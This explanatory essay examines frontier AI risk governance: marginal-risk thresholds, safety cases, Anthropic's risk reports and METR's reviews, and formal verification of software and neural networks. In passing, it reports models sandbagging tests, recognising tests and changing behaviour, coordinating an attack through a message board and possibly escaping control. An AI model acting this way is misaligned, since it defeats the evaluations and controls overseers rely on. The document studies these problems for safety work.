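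Suppose each release may add 10% to the risk, and the new level becomes the baseline for the next release. After *n* releases the risk is:

**R*ₙ* = R₀ × 1.1*ⁿ***

If each release raises the current risk by the permitted 10%, ten releases multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If the risk started at 1 in 100,000 per year, the 25th release would push it past 1 in 10,000, although every release had passed the test. Five developers with two releases a year each would reach that point in two and a half years. If the 10% were measured from a fixed baseline instead, the second release would fail, because the risk would be 21% above where it started.

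The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls this gradual rise "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that it could make the overall risk from AI grow exponentially. Developers can also pass a marginal-risk test by splitting an increase in risk into smaller steps, as the forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out. Two increases of 5% add slightly more risk than one of 10%, but each looks half as large. Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

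Supporters of marginal risk argue that it measures what the approver's decision will change. If criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, refusing to approve a second model does not remove their access to the first. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, because researchers can compare people working with and without a model but have almost no data on the probability of a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a baseline fixed in 2023 ignores later changes unrelated to AI.

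Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. In October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks allowed this in some form. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, relaxing their own safeguards would add little to the total risk.

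For misuse, this is true only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. It is less plausible for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because more people would be using a poorly guarded model. It is weaker still for loss of control, because if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, there is almost a 2% chance that at least one will escape. The company must also find out how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, which is hard even for its own model.

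A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gives a calculation that supports both sides of the debate over marginal risk. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to build one determines the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that its AI is misaligned. The chance of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89.3%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%. Each of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points, so an approver who looked only at marginal risk might let all three continue, even though this risk would fall to zero if they all stopped.

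Marginal risk is therefore useful for deciding which safeguard to add or which of two models to release, but an approver also needs a limit on total risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical limit, but the company promises to report when it considers the absolute risk significant, even if its own share is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

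### Refusal by default

Under the strictest standard, the approver refuses unless the developer can show that the system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart propose a standard of this kind, under which developers must justify the assumptions behind their tests. For high-risk systems, development itself would stop unless the assumptions held "with very high probability".

This rule would be drastic today. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot properly justify several of the assumptions. For example, nobody has a method for predicting how much more training would take a model from showing a warning sign to having the dangerous ability, or whether there is any gap at all. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to halt much of frontier development until researchers found such methods.

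Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for preparing a wider halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its Technical Governance Team, proposes that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI work. Governments might, for instance, monitor large computing facilities and control specialised chips. The team wants this to lead to a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until researchers have good reason to believe they can continue without risking catastrophe. It says the moratorium could last decades.

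Justifying a halt requires a far less complete threat model than justifying approval, because nobody has to list every way a particular model could do harm. The case for a halt must still show convincingly that the overall danger is large. MIRI's team thinks loss of control is the default outcome of building AI much more capable than humans in the near term. Readers who think loss of control is unlikely will see less reason for a moratorium, but they might still want the Off Switch, which would let governments respond if new evidence changed their minds.

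### Delayed benefits and less careful competitors

The most obvious downside of refusing approval is that it delays AI's benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects enormous benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty. MIRI's team lists slower benefits among the drawbacks of its plan, along with the difficulty of carrying it out.

Supporters of a halt can answer that society can still enjoy a delayed benefit later but may never recover from a catastrophe. This is a strong answer if the catastrophe is human extinction. But a patient who dies before a delayed treatment arrives never benefits from it, and the answer does little to justify refusing a model whose worst plausible harm is limited. An approver who measures a model's marginal risk should also measure its marginal benefit. If similar models are already available, refusing another loses only its improvement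 over them.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. An approver can ask for better safeguards before approving a model, rather than only accepting or rejecting it as submitted.

A second objection is that refusal may help less careful competitors. Anthropic used to say it would not train or deploy models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied it would otherwise pause. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

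In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning, but say it obliges Anthropic to push harder for regulation that would bind everyone. The competitor argument is much weaker against a rule that applies to all developers. MIRI's plan is international for this reason, and the objection to it is then about enforcement. Koessler and colleagues warn of the alternative, in which every company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

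*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that competition with China is a poor reason to abandon strict risk thresholds, because the United States developed such thresholds during its nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. This precedent shows that a country can keep safety limits while racing, though reactors and weapons were easier to count than copies of an AI model.

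*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. It is too early to tell whether rivals will follow or take its customers.

### Two kinds of error and the burden of proof

An approver can make two mistakes, approving a dangerous model or refusing a safe one. Stricter rules make the first mistake rarer and the second more common. In this invented example, 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the cost of wrongly refusing a safe model is one unit:

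| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused | Total cost if each disaster costs 50 units | Total cost if each disaster costs 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve unless someone shows danger | 6 | 10 | 310 | 6,010 |
| Refuse unless the developer shows safety | 1 | 700 | 750 | 1,700 |

The strict rule does better when a disaster is more than 138 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. It is therefore easier to defend for models that might help start a pandemic than for those that might give bad tax advice. Better evidence would improve both rules, because approvers could identify more of the safe models and more of the dangerous ones.

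The two rules differ in who has the burden of proof. If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, approval is worthwhile only when the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 1 in 1,000. Suppose the evidence shows only that this chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so nobody can prove which side of the threshold it is on. The approver will then approve the model if a critic must prove that the chance is above the threshold, and refuse it if the developer must prove that it is below. Many decisions about frontier models will be like this, because current threat models are incomplete and current tests are uncertain.

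An approver can also shift the burden of proof to the developer as models become more capable. Critics would have to show that a model below a capability threshold is dangerous, while the developer would have to show that a model above it is safe. The two sides would then argue about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic resisted this incentive in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

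The date when a threshold is crossed can be just as uncertain. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and counts it as met if the company either observes or expects the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents from November 2026. One says that Anthropic has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. The other, dated a day earlier, says that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Counting expectations makes the company act earlier but also causes some false alarms.

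Somebody must also judge whether the developer has met its burden of proof. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi welcomes the company's honesty about dropping its firm limits, but complains that it now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. A developer that assesses its own proof may sincerely believe it has met a high standard, but it also has an interest in releasing its product.

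## Safety cases

A developer that has to prove its model safe must set out the proof so that others can check it. In aviation, nuclear power, rail and several other industries, companies do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to write similar documents. In a safety case, the threat model is one part of the argument, which makes it easier to see how much depends on it.

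### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a bank wants a model to answer customers' letters. The claim it must establish is that the model will not reveal one customer's details to another. The evidence might be a test in which the model answered 5,000 letters without a leak. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, in this case that the test letters resemble real ones. A defeater is a reason why a step might fail. For example, a fraudster might write a letter designed to trick the model, and the test may not have included anything like it.

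Goemans and colleagues mostly build arguments by decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into smaller ones. The bank could split its claim into "the model can open only the file of the customer named in the letter" and "staff have checked that this customer wrote it". Substitution replaces a claim about something hard to observe with a claim about something similar, as when the bank uses test letters to judge how the model will handle real ones. The developer must also claim that the parts cover the whole after a split, or that the stand-in is close enough after a substitution. Developers therefore have to consider completeness every time they split a claim, as well as when they list the threats.

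*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to write a safety case for AI. The developer describes everything it wants to deploy, including the staff and software around the models, and names the outcomes it has to rule out, such as the models' weights leaving the company's servers. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders cannot steal those weights. It then divides the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as one AI agent and the filter that checks its output, and argues that no part is likely to cause one of those outcomes by itself. Finally, it considers what the parts could do together. At this step, a developer would have to deal with models that coordinate an attack through a message board, as OpenAI's did.

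Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to challenge the safety case by writing an opposing "risk case", and the approver to decide after hearing both sides. Approval would last for a fixed period, and auditors would keep checking whether the safety case still held. If it didn't, the approver would withdraw approval immediately.

Safety cases in traditional engineering need less of this upkeep. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, so its safety case stays largely the same until the design changes. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not know when the model changes, because the supplier can update it without notice.

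### A template for showing that a model cannot hack

Goemans and colleagues, researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The template has nine levels, numbered 0 to 8.

Level 0 is the overall claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk. The template does not quantify "unacceptable" because Goemans and colleagues thought a number would suggest false precision. Level 1 divides the risk by area, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the rest of the template covers only cyber attacks.

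Level 2 divides cyber attacks into conventional and novel ones. The developer cannot test for novel attacks, so it must show that it is watching for them, will revise the case if one appears, and can take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues note two defeaters: harm may spread before monitoring catches it, and a company has strong reasons not to shut down its own product.

At level 3 the developer breaks conventional attacks into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a non-expert uses the model to find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may need help from a national cyber agency to list them.

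Level 4 turns the example into proxy tasks, with one set of hacking puzzles for finding flaws, another for exploiting them, and a pass mark for each. Level 5 concerns whether the puzzles and pass marks are adequate. To set a meaningful pass mark, the developer must know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on.

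Level 6 covers how to run the tests. The developer might watch people use the model through a chat window, or test it as an agent. This matters because a skilled attacker could build an agent that does better than a person chatting with the same model. Level 7 gives the results, with an independent check for errors. Level 8 considers whether a low score may be misleading because of weak elicitation or sandbagging.

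At six of the nine levels, the developer has to claim that it has left out nothing important:

| Level | What the developer claims to have covered | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every major area of risk, and the areas' combined risk | Outside assessments and standard hazard analyses |
| 2 | Every kind of cyber attack | None needed, since an attack is either conventional or novel |
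| 3 | The conventional attacks that matter, or at least the easiest | Risk modelling by outside experts, or their review of the developer's own |
| 5 | Every relevant feature of the proxy tasks | None |
| 6 | The ways of running the test that matter | Expert opinion |
| 8 | Every important reason for a misleadingly low score | None |

The claim at level 2 is true by definition, but only because every unforeseen attack goes into the novel category, which the developer monitors but does not test. Goemans and colleagues mark the claims at levels 5 and 8 as assumptions without evidence. They describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for safety cases in frontier AI.

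Parts of the template are already out of date. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the frontier models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but OpenAI's o3 sandbagged in a test the following year. The template's risk models also assume a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues left attacks by an AI acting alone to future research because they considered such attacks speculative, so a developer who completed the template would still not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

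### Four reasons a model might be safe

The template is an inability argument, one of four kinds that Clymer and colleagues distinguish. They compare the four kinds to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may say the diamond is safe (deference). They expected developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as models became more capable.

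Inability arguments work well for weak models. To leave a margin of safety for later improvements in tools and prompts, a developer can show that the model also fails much easier versions of the dangerous task. But Clymer and colleagues expected these arguments to stop working as models improved, because a system that could do half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

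A developer can no longer make an inability argument about hacking for a model that broke into AISI's hardest network on every completed run, because no margin is left. Inability arguments are also getting harder to make about automated AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models' abilities in this area are also becoming harder to measure. A developer can still use an inability argument for a much weaker model, or for a particular danger that the leading models are still far from being able to cause.

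In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model has the dangerous ability but argues that safeguards prevent anyone from using it to cause a disaster. The developer assumes that some users, or the model itself, will try their best to get past the safeguards, and has testers do the same. Containment arguments are control arguments that rely on limiting what the model can reach. Control arguments now matter most for releasing the most capable models, and outsiders can check them by attacking the safeguards.

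Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content. Anthropic then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon. Any control argument that relied on those filters during the gap was weaker than it seemed.

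In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could do harm but will not. The developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use, when millions of users may put far more effort into misleading the model than the testers did. A rare input that never came up in testing might also trigger disastrous behaviour. Clymer and colleagues discuss two possible ways around these problems. A developer could show that the model is not just behaving well until it gets a chance to misbehave, or could read from its internal workings whether it regards its own actions as harmful. They thought both would probably require fundamental research advances. As of late 2026, models can often recognise a test and change their behaviour, so good test results can support a safety case but are not enough on their own.

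Deference means accepting the judgement of an AI adviser that is at least as reliable as human experts. The developer must first show that the adviser is trustworthy, so deference is not yet available either. Of the 16 more specific arguments that Clymer and colleagues rated, none got top marks for being practical, strong and applicable to very powerful systems.

### How doubt accumulates

Goemans and colleagues' template treats each claim as simply true or false, though they suggest giving claims probabilities in future. Suppose a safety case has five steps, all of which must hold, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the steps are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is:

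**0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77**

If a safety case depends on five independent steps, the developer would need to be about 99% confident in each step to be 95% confident in the whole argument. If the developer is only 95% confident in each step and the steps are not independent, confidence in the whole argument can range from 75%, when no two steps would ever fail together, to 95%, when they would all fail together.

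The other 23% is the chance that the argument has a broken step, though the model may still be safe even then. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is not. The overall chance is then (0.77 × 0.0001) + (0.23 × 0.01), or about 0.0024. This is about 24 times the developer's figure, which assumes the argument is sound, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

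A second argument helps if it can support the claim by itself. Two independent arguments, each with a 77% chance of being sound, would both fail only about 5% of the time. But arguments often share a step. If both assume that the same threat model is complete, and the developer is 95% confident that it is, the developer's confidence that at least one argument is sound rises from 77% to only about 92%. Adding more arguments that rely on the same threat model can never raise that confidence above 95%.

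### Risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic has published several documents, called risk reports, that resemble safety cases. It wrote a pilot report in 2025 as practice for commitments that might later apply to its models. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. It published an internal review and an outside review alongside the report.

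In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

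METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. An approver deciding before the release would not have had the evidence from after it.

The problem of partial automation became more important in Anthropic's next report, which appeared in August and covered February to July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR was allowed to read. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the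 true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a factor of 2.

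METR also made its own estimate. Most of its team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is too wide to prove from the benchmark alone whether the true factor is above or below 2.

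Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because the company thought it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. With a review like this, the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. This is an improvement, since METR does not profit from releasing the model, but Anthropic still decided what METR could see and publish.

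An outside organisation can also write the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. The companies' redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

In 2006 a Nimrod, an ageing reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed its safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases",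 so that evaluators would concentrate on what might fail.

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the more general criticism that people whose task is to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. Clymer and colleagues also cite her point that safety cases often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice. Anthropic's public wording on acceleration fitted its central estimate but was more reassuring than the private version, which included the possibility that the true figure was above 2. Leveson would expect a difference in this direction, though one example is weak evidence of a general bias.

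Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed the method for mature technologies, and it becomes less useful when dangers are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe effects.

Defenders reply that developers already make these arguments without writing them down. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template does not guarantee safety, but expect that writing out each assumption will make the reasoning more rigorous and show people exactly where they disagree. Publishing can also expose mistakes. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of these reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld.

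Writing down assumptions helps only if somebody challenges them. Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into the opposing risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators pay for it. The two sides would argue in several rounds, partly in person, as outside experts do on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. This is the most direct answer to Leveson's criticism, because a challenger whose task is to find defeaters has the opposite bias from the developer. METR's reviews suggest that this can work. In May it criticised Anthropic for overlooking acceleration short of full automation, and by November it had estimated that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI.

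A challenger can still miss a danger that the developer also missed. Ziosi and colleagues' objection therefore remains strong for severe and unfamiliar failures.

An expiry date limits how long an approver relies on a safety case that is no longer correct. It also forces the developer to review the case when something changes, and even a small change can matter. In an experiment in *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), three AI agents decided how much to contribute to a shared fund, and if they contributed too little, the rules eliminated the poorest agent. In single-round games between copies of GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 22% of games when the prompt did not state who would be eliminated, and in 81% when it did, although the payoffs were the same. The choice of model mattered too, since a rule that eliminated the richest agent was the safest of five for one model and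 the most dangerous for four others. The game was very simple, but the results support Chen's proposal that developers redo a safety case whenever the model, the prompt, the available resources or the rules change.

At the current pace of AI development, a safety case can be out of date before its review is finished. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published its verdict in May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

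## Mathematical proof of safety

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system always meets a requirement. A proof can cover every case, including those nobody would think to test, whereas even a large number of tests can only sample what the system does. The proof requires mathematical descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the requirement.

Take a hospital pump that gives a patient a painkiller, with a limit of 10 milligrams an hour. Its controller keeps a running total, *T*, which goes back to 0 at the start of each hour. When someone requests *r* milligrams, the pump gives *r* or 10 − *T*, whichever is smaller, and the controller adds that amount to *T*. The proof that *T* never exceeds 10 has two steps:

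1. At the start of the hour *T* is 0, which is within the limit.
2. If *T* is within the limit before a request, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the new total is at most *T* + (10 − *T*) = 10.

This covers any number of requests, of any size and in any order. The proof is correct, but the patient can still get an overdose:

- The description of the system may be wrong. If a faulty program requests −5 milligrams, the controller lowers *T* by 5, but the pump can't take the drug back out of the patient. The controller will later allow 5 milligrams too many.
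- The requirement may not be what the hospital meant. The pump can give 10 milligrams at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:00, which respects the limit for each hour on the clock.
- The description of the surroundings may leave something out, such as a nurse who gives the same drug by hand.

A proof is therefore a conditional guarantee, and someone still has to check the assumptions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

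*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the best-known plan for applying mathematical proof to advanced AI. It argues that above some level of risk or ability, developers should have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that tests alone can't supply one. It compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of why bridges stand up.

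Their guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of failure, that others can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
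|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the requirement holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: human judges go by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
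| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 8: a search that shows how many possibilities remain unchecked | 10: a proven bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above on its scale. Most of the tests developers run on frontier models would be at levels 1 to 4.

A strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. Suppose the world model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that the AI stays safe for *n* steps, Dalrymple and colleagues show that the AI will be safe in the real world with probability at least:

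**(1 − 0.0001)*ⁿ***

This is about 90% for 1,000 steps and about 37% for 10,000. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong prediction need not cause harm, but the proof does not guarantee this.

### What the work has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do useful work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

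The plan changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the agency had cancelled a strand of work on specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the same abilities. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), his successor, Ammann, wrote that £18 million had moved from that strand to software tools for verification. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. The leading attempt at guaranteed safe AI is therefore now mostly an effort to use AI to verify other systems. This may reduce the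 damage a dangerous model can do, but it doesn't give an approver proof that the model is safe.

AI companies produced the largest proofs of 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Each test contains a rough requirement that the program should not crash on these inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the team automatically converted the tests into formal requirements, and that Claude then proved that the libraries met them for every input up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than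 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines. For comparison, CompCert, a verified compiler that humans wrote in the 2000s, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). At that rate, 180 million lines would take almost 13,000 person-years. Machine-written proofs are probably much wordier, so the real saving is smaller, but still very large.

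In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the core encryption of the messaging app Signal, down to the individual machine instructions.

Each of these proofs covers less than its headline suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's guarantees cover 239 specific entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most real servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. However, the security firm Zellic published a proof for a complete x86 program a week later, which Leip (2026) describes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The Signal proof covered a small program built for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's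 library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

A banking program might run without crashing but send money to the wrong account. Programmers call this kind of error a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs are hard to detect because they break rules that nobody has written down.

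### Attacks from outside the proof

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what all other programs may do. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and in 2009 its developers published a proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. Ammann notes that seL4 also held up in practice when professional testers mounted sustained attacks on it in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

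Researchers later proved that seL4 can also keep one program from reading another's data. But the mathematical model behind that proof doesn't include how long anything takes, so the proof doesn't rule out leaks through timing. Two programs on one processor share a small, fast memory called a cache. When the first program loads data into the cache, it pushes out some of the second program's data, and the second program's next read is slower. By timing its reads, the second program can work out which parts of memory the first one used, and from that perhaps a secret key. In 2014 David Cock, Gernot Heiser and colleagues measured leaks of this kind on seL4 and found that defences which had worked well on older processors worked less well on newer ones.

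Wi-Fi had a similar problem. Researchers had proved that when a laptop and a router agree on an encryption key, the key stays secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick a device into installing the same key twice. This reset a counter and made the encryption repeat, so the attacker could read messages without learning the key. The theorem was still true, but users needed more than a secret key.

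Attackers can also target the hardware that the software runs on. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row, which changes data that no program was allowed to touch. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have hacked verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. They propose extending the proofs to the hardware, with processors, sensors and memory that each come with a proof based on physics and reveal any tampering. This would close many of the gaps, but the proofs would then rest on assumptions about how factories make the chips and who can access them.

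A proof therefore changes the threat model without replacing it. Once a developer has proved that a program has no memory errors, its security team can stop looking for them and should turn to timing, hardware, staff and anything else the proof leaves out, as attackers will.

### Proofs about networks and proofs about guards

The 2026 proofs covered programs that follow instructions people can read. None covered a neural network, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weights set during training.

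Researchers have proved properties of some networks, mostly small ones. A landmark 2017 result concerned an experimental collision-warning system for aircraft, whose networks had 300 artificial neurons each. One proved property was that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, a certain output stays below a fixed limit. For a given input, each neuron is either active or inactive, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one at a time.

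Verification tools get round this by calculating with ranges. Suppose a neuron computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The tool calculates ranges like this layer by layer to the end of the network. The ranges tend to grow along the way because the tool ignores how values depend on each other. If a later neuron subtracts *x* from a copy of *x*, the answer is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. After many layers, the final range can be too wide to prove anything. Better tools track some of these dependencies, but they need much more computing power.

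In a 2022 competition between tools for proving properties of neural networks, the largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights. The task was to prove that small changes to some of an image's pixels would not change the label the network gave it. Some open-weight language models have about a trillion weights, over 7,000 times as many. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved how accurately some very small networks of the type used in language models could pick the largest number from a short list.

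Another obstacle, besides size, is stating the property to be proved. "Small changes to these pixels do not change the label" is easy to express mathematically, but nobody knows how to express "this model never helps a terrorist" that way, and a faster verification tool would not help.

Proving something about a guard around the network is much easier than proving it about the network itself. The pump's controller limits the dose whether the requests come from a nurse, a simple program or a frontier model, so the proof doesn't depend on how the model works. A closed set of actions has the same advantage. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, if the verifier can show that an AI's outputs meet the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the AI.

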